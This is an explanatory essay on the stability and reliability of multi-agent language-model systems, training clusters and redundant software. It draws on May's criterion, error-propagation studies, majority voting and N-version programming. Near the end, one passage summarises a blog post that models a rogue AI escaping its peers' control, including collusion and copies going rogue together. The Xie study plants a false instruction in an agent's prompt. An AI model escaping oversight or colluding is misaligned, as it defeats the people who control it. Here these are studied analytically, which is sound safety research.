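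When activity is low, φ(h) is close to gh, so each link has an effective strength of σ = gJ/√N. Every neuron affects every other, so C = 1. May's formula then gives σ√N = gJ, because N cancels. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that activity in a very large network dies away if gJ is below 1 and becomes chaotic if gJ is above 1, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

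Activity in the chaotic network stays bounded because φ levels off, which limits how strongly one neuron can drive another. May's equation holds only near the resting state, so it cannot show this. A system that fails his test may therefore fluctuate endlessly instead of collapsing.

In *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, Pazó (2024) found that strong chaos can also appear suddenly as the gain rises, for some choices of φ. This happens when φ is steeper a short distance from zero than at zero, so moderate disturbances are amplified more than very small ones.

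Dividing the weights by √N removes the dependence on size. If the weights kept a standard deviation of 0.05 and the gain were 1, a network of 100 neurons would score 0.5 on May's test, one of 400 would be at the threshold, and one of 900 would score 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, all three would score 0.5. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) gives the equivalent result for systems that change in steps. If the variance of the links is σ²/N, the threshold is at σ = 1 for any large N.

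Designers of artificial neural networks commonly use the same principle to set the starting weights, so that signals neither explode nor fade as layers get wider. The threshold shows that extra width need not cause instability. But training makes the weights far from random, so we can't use the threshold to determine whether a larger trained language model behaves more steadily.

### What the condition would require of AI agents

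No published study appears to have tested May's formula on groups of language-model agents by measuring their couplings and damping, changing the number of agents, and checking whether the group recovers as predicted. Such a test would require a number that describes each agent's state, such as the probability that it gives a certain answer, and a steady state the group could return to. Small changes in an agent's input would also have to cause roughly proportional changes in its output. Language models often don't meet this last condition, because changing one word of a message may do nothing or reverse the answer. Averaging over many runs might make the response smooth enough.

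Instability also requires the agents' influences to run in loops. Gardner points out that if effects pass only one way along a sequence of variables, the system always settles, however strong the links are. A pipeline of agents that never send work back would therefore recover in May's sense at any length. But in Bu and colleagues' four-agent pipeline, an early error still ruined many final answers. Recovery in May's sense is a poor guide to the reliability of a system that does each task once. It is more informative about debates and teams that revise their work repeatedly.

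May's components adjust continuously, but *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) observes that language models act at sparse and generally irregular moments. This difference in timing can make a correcting loop unstable. Suppose agent A's next deviation is 1.2 times agent B's last one, and B's is 1.2 times A's in the opposite direction. In May's equation, which includes constant damping, the disturbance would die out. If the agents fully replace their positions each round, it grows by 44% every two rounds. Agents that correct each other therefore don't automatically get the stability advantage of predator–prey pairs.

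The links between agents are also unlikely to be random. Agents that tend to adopt one another's answers have mostly positive links, so the tighter limit for such links would apply. An orchestrator also breaks the rule that size doesn't affect stability when the average number of links per agent stays constant. If the orchestrator and each of its n workers push each other in the same direction with strength 0.3, the quantity to compare with the damping is 0.3√n. This exceeds a damping of 1 at the twelfth worker, although each worker has only one link in each direction.

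*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applies a related theory to real models. Six agents built on three language models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' earlier answers. In the theory, the false claims in each round equal those in the previous round multiplied by a matrix of influences, plus new errors. Without new errors, false claims die out if all the matrix's eigenvalues have an absolute value below 1.

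Jamshidi reports a simpler figure, the average total influence on an agent, called the reproduction number. When the agents were attacked and had no defence, it was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a network where every agent was connected to every other, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. The share of false claims rose in the same order, from 9.1% to 12.6% to 13.9%.

This is decent evidence that topology affects the spread of errors, but weak evidence for a threshold. All the networks compared had six agents. Jamshidi calculated the agents' influence on each other from an assumed formula based on their confidence, disagreement and network position, rather than measuring it by changing one agent's message and observing the others. Even in the ring, where the reproduction number was below 1, false claims increased by 18% between the first and last rounds. New errors could explain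 the increase, but in that case the reproduction number alone does not predict whether errors will grow.

A purely theoretical analysis ranks the topologies differently. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) considers models that keep updating themselves while influencing one another. With five models, the system stays stable up to a coupling strength of 0.40 if all are connected to one another, 0.124 in a ring and 0.10 in a star, where every link runs through one hub. With ten fully connected models, the limit rises to 0.90, so adding components in this case lets the system stay stable under stronger coupling.

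Both papers find the hub the worst arrangement, but they rank the ring and the fully connected network in opposite order. In Jamshidi's theory all influences are positive, so each extra link can add to the total. Nagaraj fixes the total influence on each model, so extra links divide it among more sources. He also has each model move in the opposite direction to the others' average deviation. His simulations solve these equations and involve no trained models. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also makes each agent's incoming influences add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue of its influence map is the same for any number of agents. Because this result follows from how the influences are scaled, it is not evidence about how real agents respond.

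It is not yet known whether an agent that reads ten messages is swayed more, in total, than one that reads two. Adding agents may do little to destabilise the group if the total influence on each agent stays the same, but if every message adds influence in the same direction, a fully connected group could reach its stability limit at a modest size. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) comes nearest to measuring this, by estimating agents' responses from paired runs of a fixed workflow.

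## How errors build up along a chain, and how checking stops them

For a pipeline of agents that does each task once, the relevant kind of stability is reliability. Each extra step can introduce errors, but extra components can also check the steps.

### Reliability in series

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability p. If the errors are independent, meaning a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a task of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a task of 100 steps about 37%. A task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

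If a checker after each step corrects 90% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The system then has twice as many components and is much more reliable.

The placement of checks matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose a single checker examines only the final result, rejects 90% of wrong results and triggers a new attempt after each rejection. For the 100-step task, 85% of the results it accepts are right, close to the 90% achieved by checking every step. For a 1,000-step task, only 0.04% are right, because almost every attempt contains an error and the checker accepts a tenth of those. Checking every step of the longer task would raise this to 37%.

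These figures assume that the checker's misses are random. A checker built on the same model as the worker will probably share some of its mistakes, so the 90% success rate is probably too high for real agents. If the checker caught only 30% of errors, the 100 steps would succeed about half the time. On the other hand, pⁿ may underestimate how often real agents succeed without a checker, because if errors cluster in a few bad runs, more of the other runs contain none. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest at no step, so the task succeeds 99% of the time although each step still has a 1% error rate.

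The formula also treats every error as fatal. But an agent may ignore a mistake in its input, repair it, pass it on, or make it worse, and only measurement can show which.

### Following an error from agent to agent

Kim and colleagues reported a 17.2-fold increase in the error rate for independent agents, but the error rate of a whole system doesn't show how errors spread through it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* presents a method for tracing them, called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). It measures how each agent reacts to errors in its input and uses these reactions to predict how much the final answer will change.

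The researchers run each question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model compares the two versions of every message and scores how much they differ, from 0 to 1, on each of four measures: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task. Every agent therefore has four scores for the change in what it read and four for the change in what it wrote.

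The method fits two matrices for each agent from about 100 of these comparisons. The first describes how the planted error and the changes in earlier agents' messages combine to change the agent's input. The second, the response matrix, describes how a change in the input changes the output. For example, one entry might show that 0.6 of a factual error in the input remains in the output as a factual error, and another might show that a factual error also makes the output less relevant. The agent absorbs some of the error if an entry is below 1 and amplifies the error if the entry is above 1.

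The method predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying the matrices along each path from the planted error to the answer, then adding the products. In a simplified case with one kind of error, a first agent passes on 0.8 of a change to each of two middle agents, each of them passes on 0.5 of what it receives, and a final agent passes on 0.6 of the change in each message. Each path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the answer changes by 0.48 of the original error. A third middle agent would raise this to 0.72 if the final agent gave every message the same weight as before, but would leave it at 0.48 if the final agent divided the same total weight among three messages. When a workflow contains a feedback loop, the method treats each round as a new set of agents, so all paths are finite and the prediction needs no stability threshold like May's.

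The researchers tested the method on six workflows: a sequence, parallel answers followed by a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. They built each from three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters and used questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to the error. The predicted and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Direct regression, which fits one matrix from the planted error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47.

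REPA is much better at ranking the conditions than at predicting the size of the response. Its average error on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. REPA also distinguishes errors that reach all the agents from errors that reach only one, which direct regression does not, and this may explain part of its advantage. The scores are another weakness. The scoring model agreed well with two stronger models about factual errors but less well about invented content, and the researchers acknowledge that this check does not validate the scores behind their predictions.

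Errors did much more damage when they reached every agent. When the researchers put a factual error into the material that all the agents read, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average across the six workflows, depending on the model. The same kind of error in only one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. The drop from a shared error was especially large in the mesh built on the 14-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

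The measurements also help find the source of a fault. An agent whose output changes a lot may only be passing on an error from an earlier agent, so REPA subtracts the part of each change attributable to earlier agents. When the researchers disabled the first agent in a workflow, this method located it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. In a separate test, disabling an agent lowered accuracy from 32% to 17%, and restoring the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31%.

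### How a false claim becomes a consensus

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through groups built with six widely used software frameworks for multi-agent systems. They looked for false consensus, in which most of a group accepts the same false claim for several rounds, so the group is stable in the sense that its members agree, but their answer is wrong.

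The researchers put the claim, an outdated notice that a project's data had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, even in some groups that included a reviewer. The claim spread along chains one agent at a time. In groups with a central agent, it spread to all the workers once the central agent accepted it, and in meshes it reached almost every agent within three message steps.

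Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those for infectious disease. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

βρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. In a group of n agents who all read one another, ρ is n − 1, so larger groups are easier for a false claim to take over.

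Group size is very unlikely to have decided whether the claim took hold in the experiments. The best fit for the decentralised groups was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so even two agents that read each other would have βρ = 0.37, about fifteen times δ. For the centralised groups, the fitted δ was zero. The claim took hold mainly because agents that had accepted it almost never gave it up, and larger groups would only have spread it faster.

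The condition also misses errors that spread in a single pass. The formula describes growth through repeated circulation, so it predicts no growth in a strictly one-way chain, where ρ is zero. But if the agents readily believe what they receive, a claim can spread down the chain in one pass. In the layered arrangement that Xie and colleagues fitted, the claim reached 92% of the agents.

In centralised groups, a claim spread much further when it started at the central agent. It then reached every agent in both of the frameworks tested, while a claim that started at a worker reached 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other. The central agent filtered out most of the workers' errors, but no other agent filtered out the central agent's errors.

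Xie and colleagues also report that errors become harder to correct with time. Agents produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. Delay alone would produce much of this increase, so it is evidence that late corrections have more to undo, but not that agents resist them more strongly.

The spread to 100% of agents probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was in an agent's own instructions, which developers train models to follow. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result in most settings, although in one framework it did in 47% of runs on logic and calculation problems. The low rate in most settings fits the REPA finding that groups absorb most errors that enter at one agent.

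As a defence, Xie and colleagues put a program between the agents. It splits each message into claims and checks them against a record of confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds the message and returns it to its sender for rewriting. In tests with planted claims, the fastest version kept the claim out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest version in 94%. Agents that reviewed their own output did so in 32%. The strictest version used about 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result as the fastest.

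The researchers then removed parts of the defence to see which ones mattered. When the program still detected false claims but no longer blocked them, the success rate was 3%, compared with 2% for no defence at all, and the system used almost five times as many tokens as the unprotected one. Catching errors alone barely helped these groups, whereas the checker in the series calculation also corrects the errors it catches.

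### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out when added components can correct errors even though they make errors themselves (*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952, published in 1956). His components were simple switches, such as relays and vacuum tubes, each of which gives the wrong output with some probability ε.

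Without correction, a long computation loses its information. If a memory cell copies one bit in every cycle and flips it 1% of the time, the bit has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles. This is higher than the 37% chance that no error occurs, because a second error can cancel the first. With more cycles, the chance of the bit being right falls toward 50%, the same as a coin toss.

The remedy is to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority organ, a component that outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs carry. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority organ itself fails with probability ε, so its output is wrong with probability

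ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each majority organ malfunctions 1% of the time (ε = 1%) and its inputs are wrong 10% of the time, its output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another majority organ lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and a third stage lowers it to 1.1%. With more stages, the error rate settles just above 1%, because an output can't be more reliable than the component that produces it.

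With ε = 20%, the same arrangement increases the error rate. Inputs that are wrong 10% of the time give an output that is wrong 22% of the time after one stage and 27% after two, and further stages bring it toward 50%. If ε is above 1/6, or about 17%, voting in threes cannot keep errors from building up, however many components an engineer adds.

A complete computer needs better components than that, because many of its parts must combine different signals rather than vote on copies of the same one. Von Neumann proved that a design based on repeated tripling works if ε is below 0.73%. But each additional step triples the number of components, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many.

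The second design, called multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each computing stage is followed by a restoring stage, whose components compare wires from the bundle and bring a bundle that is mostly on or mostly off closer to all on or all off. The whole bundle carries the answer, so no single final component limits its reliability.

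Multiplexing works if ε is below about 1.07%. At ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, a bundle of 5,000 about four times in a million, and a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion. In the lectures' example, a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

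The errors within a bundle must stay independent, but ordinary wiring links them, because wires that branch from the same component are all right or all wrong together. The design therefore shuffles the wires before each restoring stage, so that each component compares wires from different sources. Without shuffling, a circuit whose signals return to the component that sent them can preserve errors, much as the agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments kept relying on a claim they had read in one another's messages.

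Later researchers extended the theory to other kinds of component. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), their constructions still alternate between computing and correcting errors, as the original did, but signals can now take more than two values. The theory therefore fits language models better, since they choose among many possible answers.

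### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When asked for a whole solution, leading models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks.

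In the researchers' system, MAKER, each agent handles a single move. Several agents receive the same position, and each proposes a move. The system keeps collecting proposals until one move has k more votes than any other.

The chance that the right move wins is easiest to calculate when only two moves are possible and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right move k votes ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong move k votes ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the odds in favour of the right move are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

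At p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead therefore makes the odds 99 times better. Over a million steps the effect is dramatic.

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance of no wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 0.99 |

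A lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average, because the votes rarely differ. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, raising the lead by one vote would be enough for a task almost a hundred times as long.

Voting costs this little only if the system votes on small pieces. If each agent instead produced blocks of 1,000 moves and the system voted on whole blocks, almost every block would contain a mistake at p = 0.99, and the votes would rarely include two correct blocks. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost would be roughly 23,000 times as high.

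The real run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. Each agent saw the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It had to give the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next agent. In trial runs, the error rate per step was on the order of one in 1,000 and did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. If errors were independent, a system with k = 3 would have about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle at that rate. With a single vote per step, the system would make about 1,000 wrong moves on average.

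The researchers set k to 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Three votes settled the great majority of steps. The number still undecided then fell exponentially with each further round, though one step took 18 rounds.

That step is a sign that the errors were not fully independent. Before the main run, the researchers tried 10,000 random steps twice and found none that went wrong both times. But at an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would produce only about 0.01 double errors in a sample of that size, so the trial would probably have found none even if double errors were ten times as common. The full run was large enough to reveal double errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but the researchers found many more such steps when they counted every response and repaired badly formatted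 ones.

MAKER reduces these shared errors by discarding suspicious responses, meaning those longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asking again. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and it kept re-analysing the position. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it removed many of the cases where two votes were both wrong.

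Voting cannot correct a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer gets only 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right one wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. Adding votes makes the wrong result more likely, and one such step in a million is enough to ruin the task. This limit is the counterpart of von Neumann's threshold, and it applies to the worst step rather than the average one.

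The Towers of Hanoi also suits the method unusually well. The position on the pegs contains everything the next agent needs, every step is about equally hard, and two votes for the same move match exactly. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether agents can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. Few office or research tasks break into such clean pieces, and in many of them two good answers would be worded differently. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with agents that also vote on how to divide up the task.

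*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses groups of agents with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which protect digital messages from noise. It finds that MAKER has the same general structure as the paper's model, but uses random repeated votes instead of exact logical checks. The theory does not cover debate in general, because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. MAKER's voters never see each other's answers, so one voter cannot persuade the others to accept a wrong answer.

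### Failures and restarts in training clusters

The computers that train large language models are also systems in series. Thousands of chips called GPUs work in step on one model, and if any of them stops, the whole job usually stops. Because failures are certain, the main concern is how quickly training resumes.

The average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs in a job. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that confirm this for jobs with more than 32 GPUs. Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 interruptions, or almost eight a day. *Checkmate* (2025) puts the failure rate in that run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per GPU-hour, so a single GPU would run for more than five years between failures. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would fail about once every two days, and a cluster of 100,000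 would fail about 48 times a day.

Without restarts, no run of this size would ever finish. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model and the state of its training, and return to the latest one after a failure. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while infrequent ones mean repeating more lost work. A formula in *SPARe* gives the interval that keeps the system available for the largest share of the time:

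Tₛ + √(Tₛ² + 2Tₛ(T_f + Tᵣ))

Here Tₛ is the time to save a checkpoint, T_f the time between failures and Tᵣ the time to restart. If saving takes ten seconds, restarting takes ten minutes and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about eight minutes. If failures are ten times as frequent, it falls to about three minutes.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how well recovery works in practice. Over three months, ByteDance's system detected 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one, across about 778,000 training jobs of all sizes. One job ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs and spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

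The system achieves this by putting speed ahead of precision. When it cannot quickly identify a faulty machine, it removes the whole group that probably contains it, often eight machines when only one or two are at fault. Spare machines that have already passed their own tests take over. A job with 1,024 machines keeps four spares. The system also saves a checkpoint after every training step, which reduces training speed by less than 0.9%, and stores backup copies outside the group of machines that would fail together.

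Four spares for 1,024 machines is far less redundancy than the 14,000 wires per bundle in von Neumann's example, mainly because the cluster can detect when a machine has stopped. It then only has to replace that machine and repeat a little work. Von Neumann's circuit cannot detect which of its signals are wrong, so it has to outvote the errors at every stage.

Even so, much larger clusters would need faster recovery. If ByteDance's GPUs failed at the rate Meta observed, the 9,600-GPU job would have had between four and five failures a day, and losing 3% of the time would mean losing about nine minutes per failure. At nine minutes per failure, a 100,000-GPU job would lose about 31% of each day. To keep the loss at 3%, recovery would have to be about ten times as fast.

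Some parts of recovery slow down as clusters grow. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that re-establishing communication among 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds. At ByteDance, restarting a job from scratch to change its code took 454 seconds with 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds with 16,384. Wan and colleagues cut these times to 46 and 65 seconds by updating the code without giving up the machines, so eight times as many GPUs added only 19 seconds.

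Failures without a clear signal are much harder to resolve. ByteDance's system took an average of 93 seconds to resolve the most common kind of GPU error, but 71 minutes when training calculations began producing invalid numbers. One possible cause is silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong result and reports no fault. The manufacturer's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of these cases, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines.

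In the meantime the error spreads, because the machines combine their results after every step and one corrupted result can alter the whole model. Any checkpoint saved after that contains the damage too, so restarting from the latest one would bring it back.

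## Redundant copies and the limit set by shared faults

A training cluster can replace a stopped machine because the failure is easy to detect. Wrong answers are harder to detect because they often look like right ones, so engineers run several copies of a component and compare their outputs. The added reliability depends on how many copies have to be right and how often they are wrong at the same time.

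### Voting among copies

Von Neumann's formula for a majority of three works for successes as well as errors. Suppose each copy is right with probability r, their errors are independent and the count of votes is always correct. All three are right with probability r³, and exactly two with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three could be the wrong one. The reliability of the vote is therefore

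r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

The vote is more reliable than a single copy only if r is above 0.5. If r is 0.9, the vote is right with probability 0.972, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If r is 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single copy.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) extends this to larger groups. If voters are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows when each voter is right more than half the time, and falls toward zero when each is right less than half the time. With r = 0.9, a majority of five voters is right 99.1% of the time. With r = 0.4, the figure is 31.7% for five voters and about 2% for 101. Extra copies magnify whatever tendency a single copy has, so voting at every step of a long task fails on any step that the model usually gets wrong.

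### When one success or one failure is enough

For some tasks, it is enough that one copy succeeds. If ten agents search independently for a bug and each has a 30% chance of finding it, at least one finds it with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the same agents voted, they would usually decide that there is no bug. The advantage depends on being able to recognise a success, for example with a test that makes the program crash.

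In other systems, one component's failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose each of n agents has permission to delete a company's database, and each independently does so by mistake in a given year with probability p. The company loses the database with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, that is 9.6% for ten agents and 63% for 100. Shared faults make voting less reliable, but they lower this risk. If all the agents always failed together, the probability would stay at 1% however many there were.

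Adding a second component can improve safety but make the service less dependable. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. If each program is independently wrong in 1% of its decisions, both are wrong in only 0.01%, but they disagree in about 2%. The second program therefore makes the trains safer but stops more of them needlessly. Backup parts can also introduce faults of their own, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued about safety devices.

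If one AI in a group turns against people, the outcome depends largely on whether the others can stop it. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a group of AIs that differ in capability, in which an AI that goes out of control escapes if it is more capable than its opposition. If the others cannot combine their efforts, only the most capable AI can escape, so the risk is the probability that this AI goes out of control. Adding more AIs does not reduce that risk, and increases it if more capable AIs are more likely to go out of control, because the most capable member of a larger group tends to be more capable.

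If the other AIs can combine their capabilities perfectly, adding more AIs makes it much less likely that the strongest exceeds the rest combined. When capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, this happens in one of 24 cases with five AIs and one in 362,880 with ten. The post also simulates imperfect cooperation. With 200 AIs of moderately different capability, the risk was very likely 1% or less, but when their capabilities differed enormously, risks above 10% were still quite likely.

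The model leaves out collusion and assumes that the AIs' capabilities are independent, so it would fit copies of a single AI badly. The copies would be equally capable, which would help the loyal ones contain a rogue, but a shared flaw might make them all go rogue at once.

### What a correlated copy is worth

A simple formula shows how correlation reduces the value of extra copies. Suppose n forecasters each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of their forecasts has an error with variance

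σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

If the forecasters were independent, the average of m forecasts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. A correlation of 0.3 therefore caps the benefit at about 3.3 independent copies.

| Copies (n) | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.77 |
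|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is realistic for some language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, so consulting all three was little better than consulting one. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

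Engineers who study common-cause failure often treat failures with a shared cause separately from independent ones. Suppose each copy of a device fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables every copy, such as a power cut. A system that needs two of three copies to work then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Using nine copies and requiring a majority to work almost eliminates system failures from independent faults, but power cuts still make the system fail 0.1% of the time. To reduce that rate, the engineer has to address the power supply. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

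### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Identical machines often wear out at different times, but identical programs contain the same design faults and fail on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports an experiment led by NASA, points out that the success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't automatically carry over to software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without contact, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. All the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output.

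Knight and Leveson tested that hope with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program that decides whether a set of radar echoes justifies launching an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program they had checked extensively.

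Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. At least two programmers considered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a line. Shared teaching does not explain the pattern, because programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had already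 exposed its ambiguities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had followed a casual classroom process. His *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990) describes a stricter one, with rules that isolate the teams, protocols for communication and explicit requirements for diversity. He and several former students also cited their own experiment with six programs, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

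In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had checked for such shared failures. The NASA-led group checked for them in 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

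Knight and Leveson have a much stronger statistical argument, but their data also show that voting helped. The average program failed 700 times per million inputs, and the average majority of three failed about 40 times, a 17-fold improvement. Had the same programs failed independently, a majority of three would have failed about once per million inputs, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra versions but would have underestimated the resulting failure rate by a factor of nearly 40. That error is serious for an aircraft, where regulators may require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their programs, and did not advise against ever using the method. Almost twenty years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) still called the correlation of faults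 a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Even so, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Where the task required the smallest circle containing three points, many programs computed the circle through all three, which can be larger. This was the most common mistake, and it appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' models.

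Majority voting among three versions lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single versions failed about 173 times on average, not far above the average for triples. Voting did not do better because 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake. Each of them failed on a few hundred inputs, mostly the same ones. About 31% of possible triples contain at least two of those 18 programs, and almost exactly that share of triples had any failures. Since fewer than half of the programs had the fault, larger groups would have outvoted it more often.

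### How alike language models' mistakes are

A group of language models has the same difficulty whenever its members share a misconception. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, which is the figure cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

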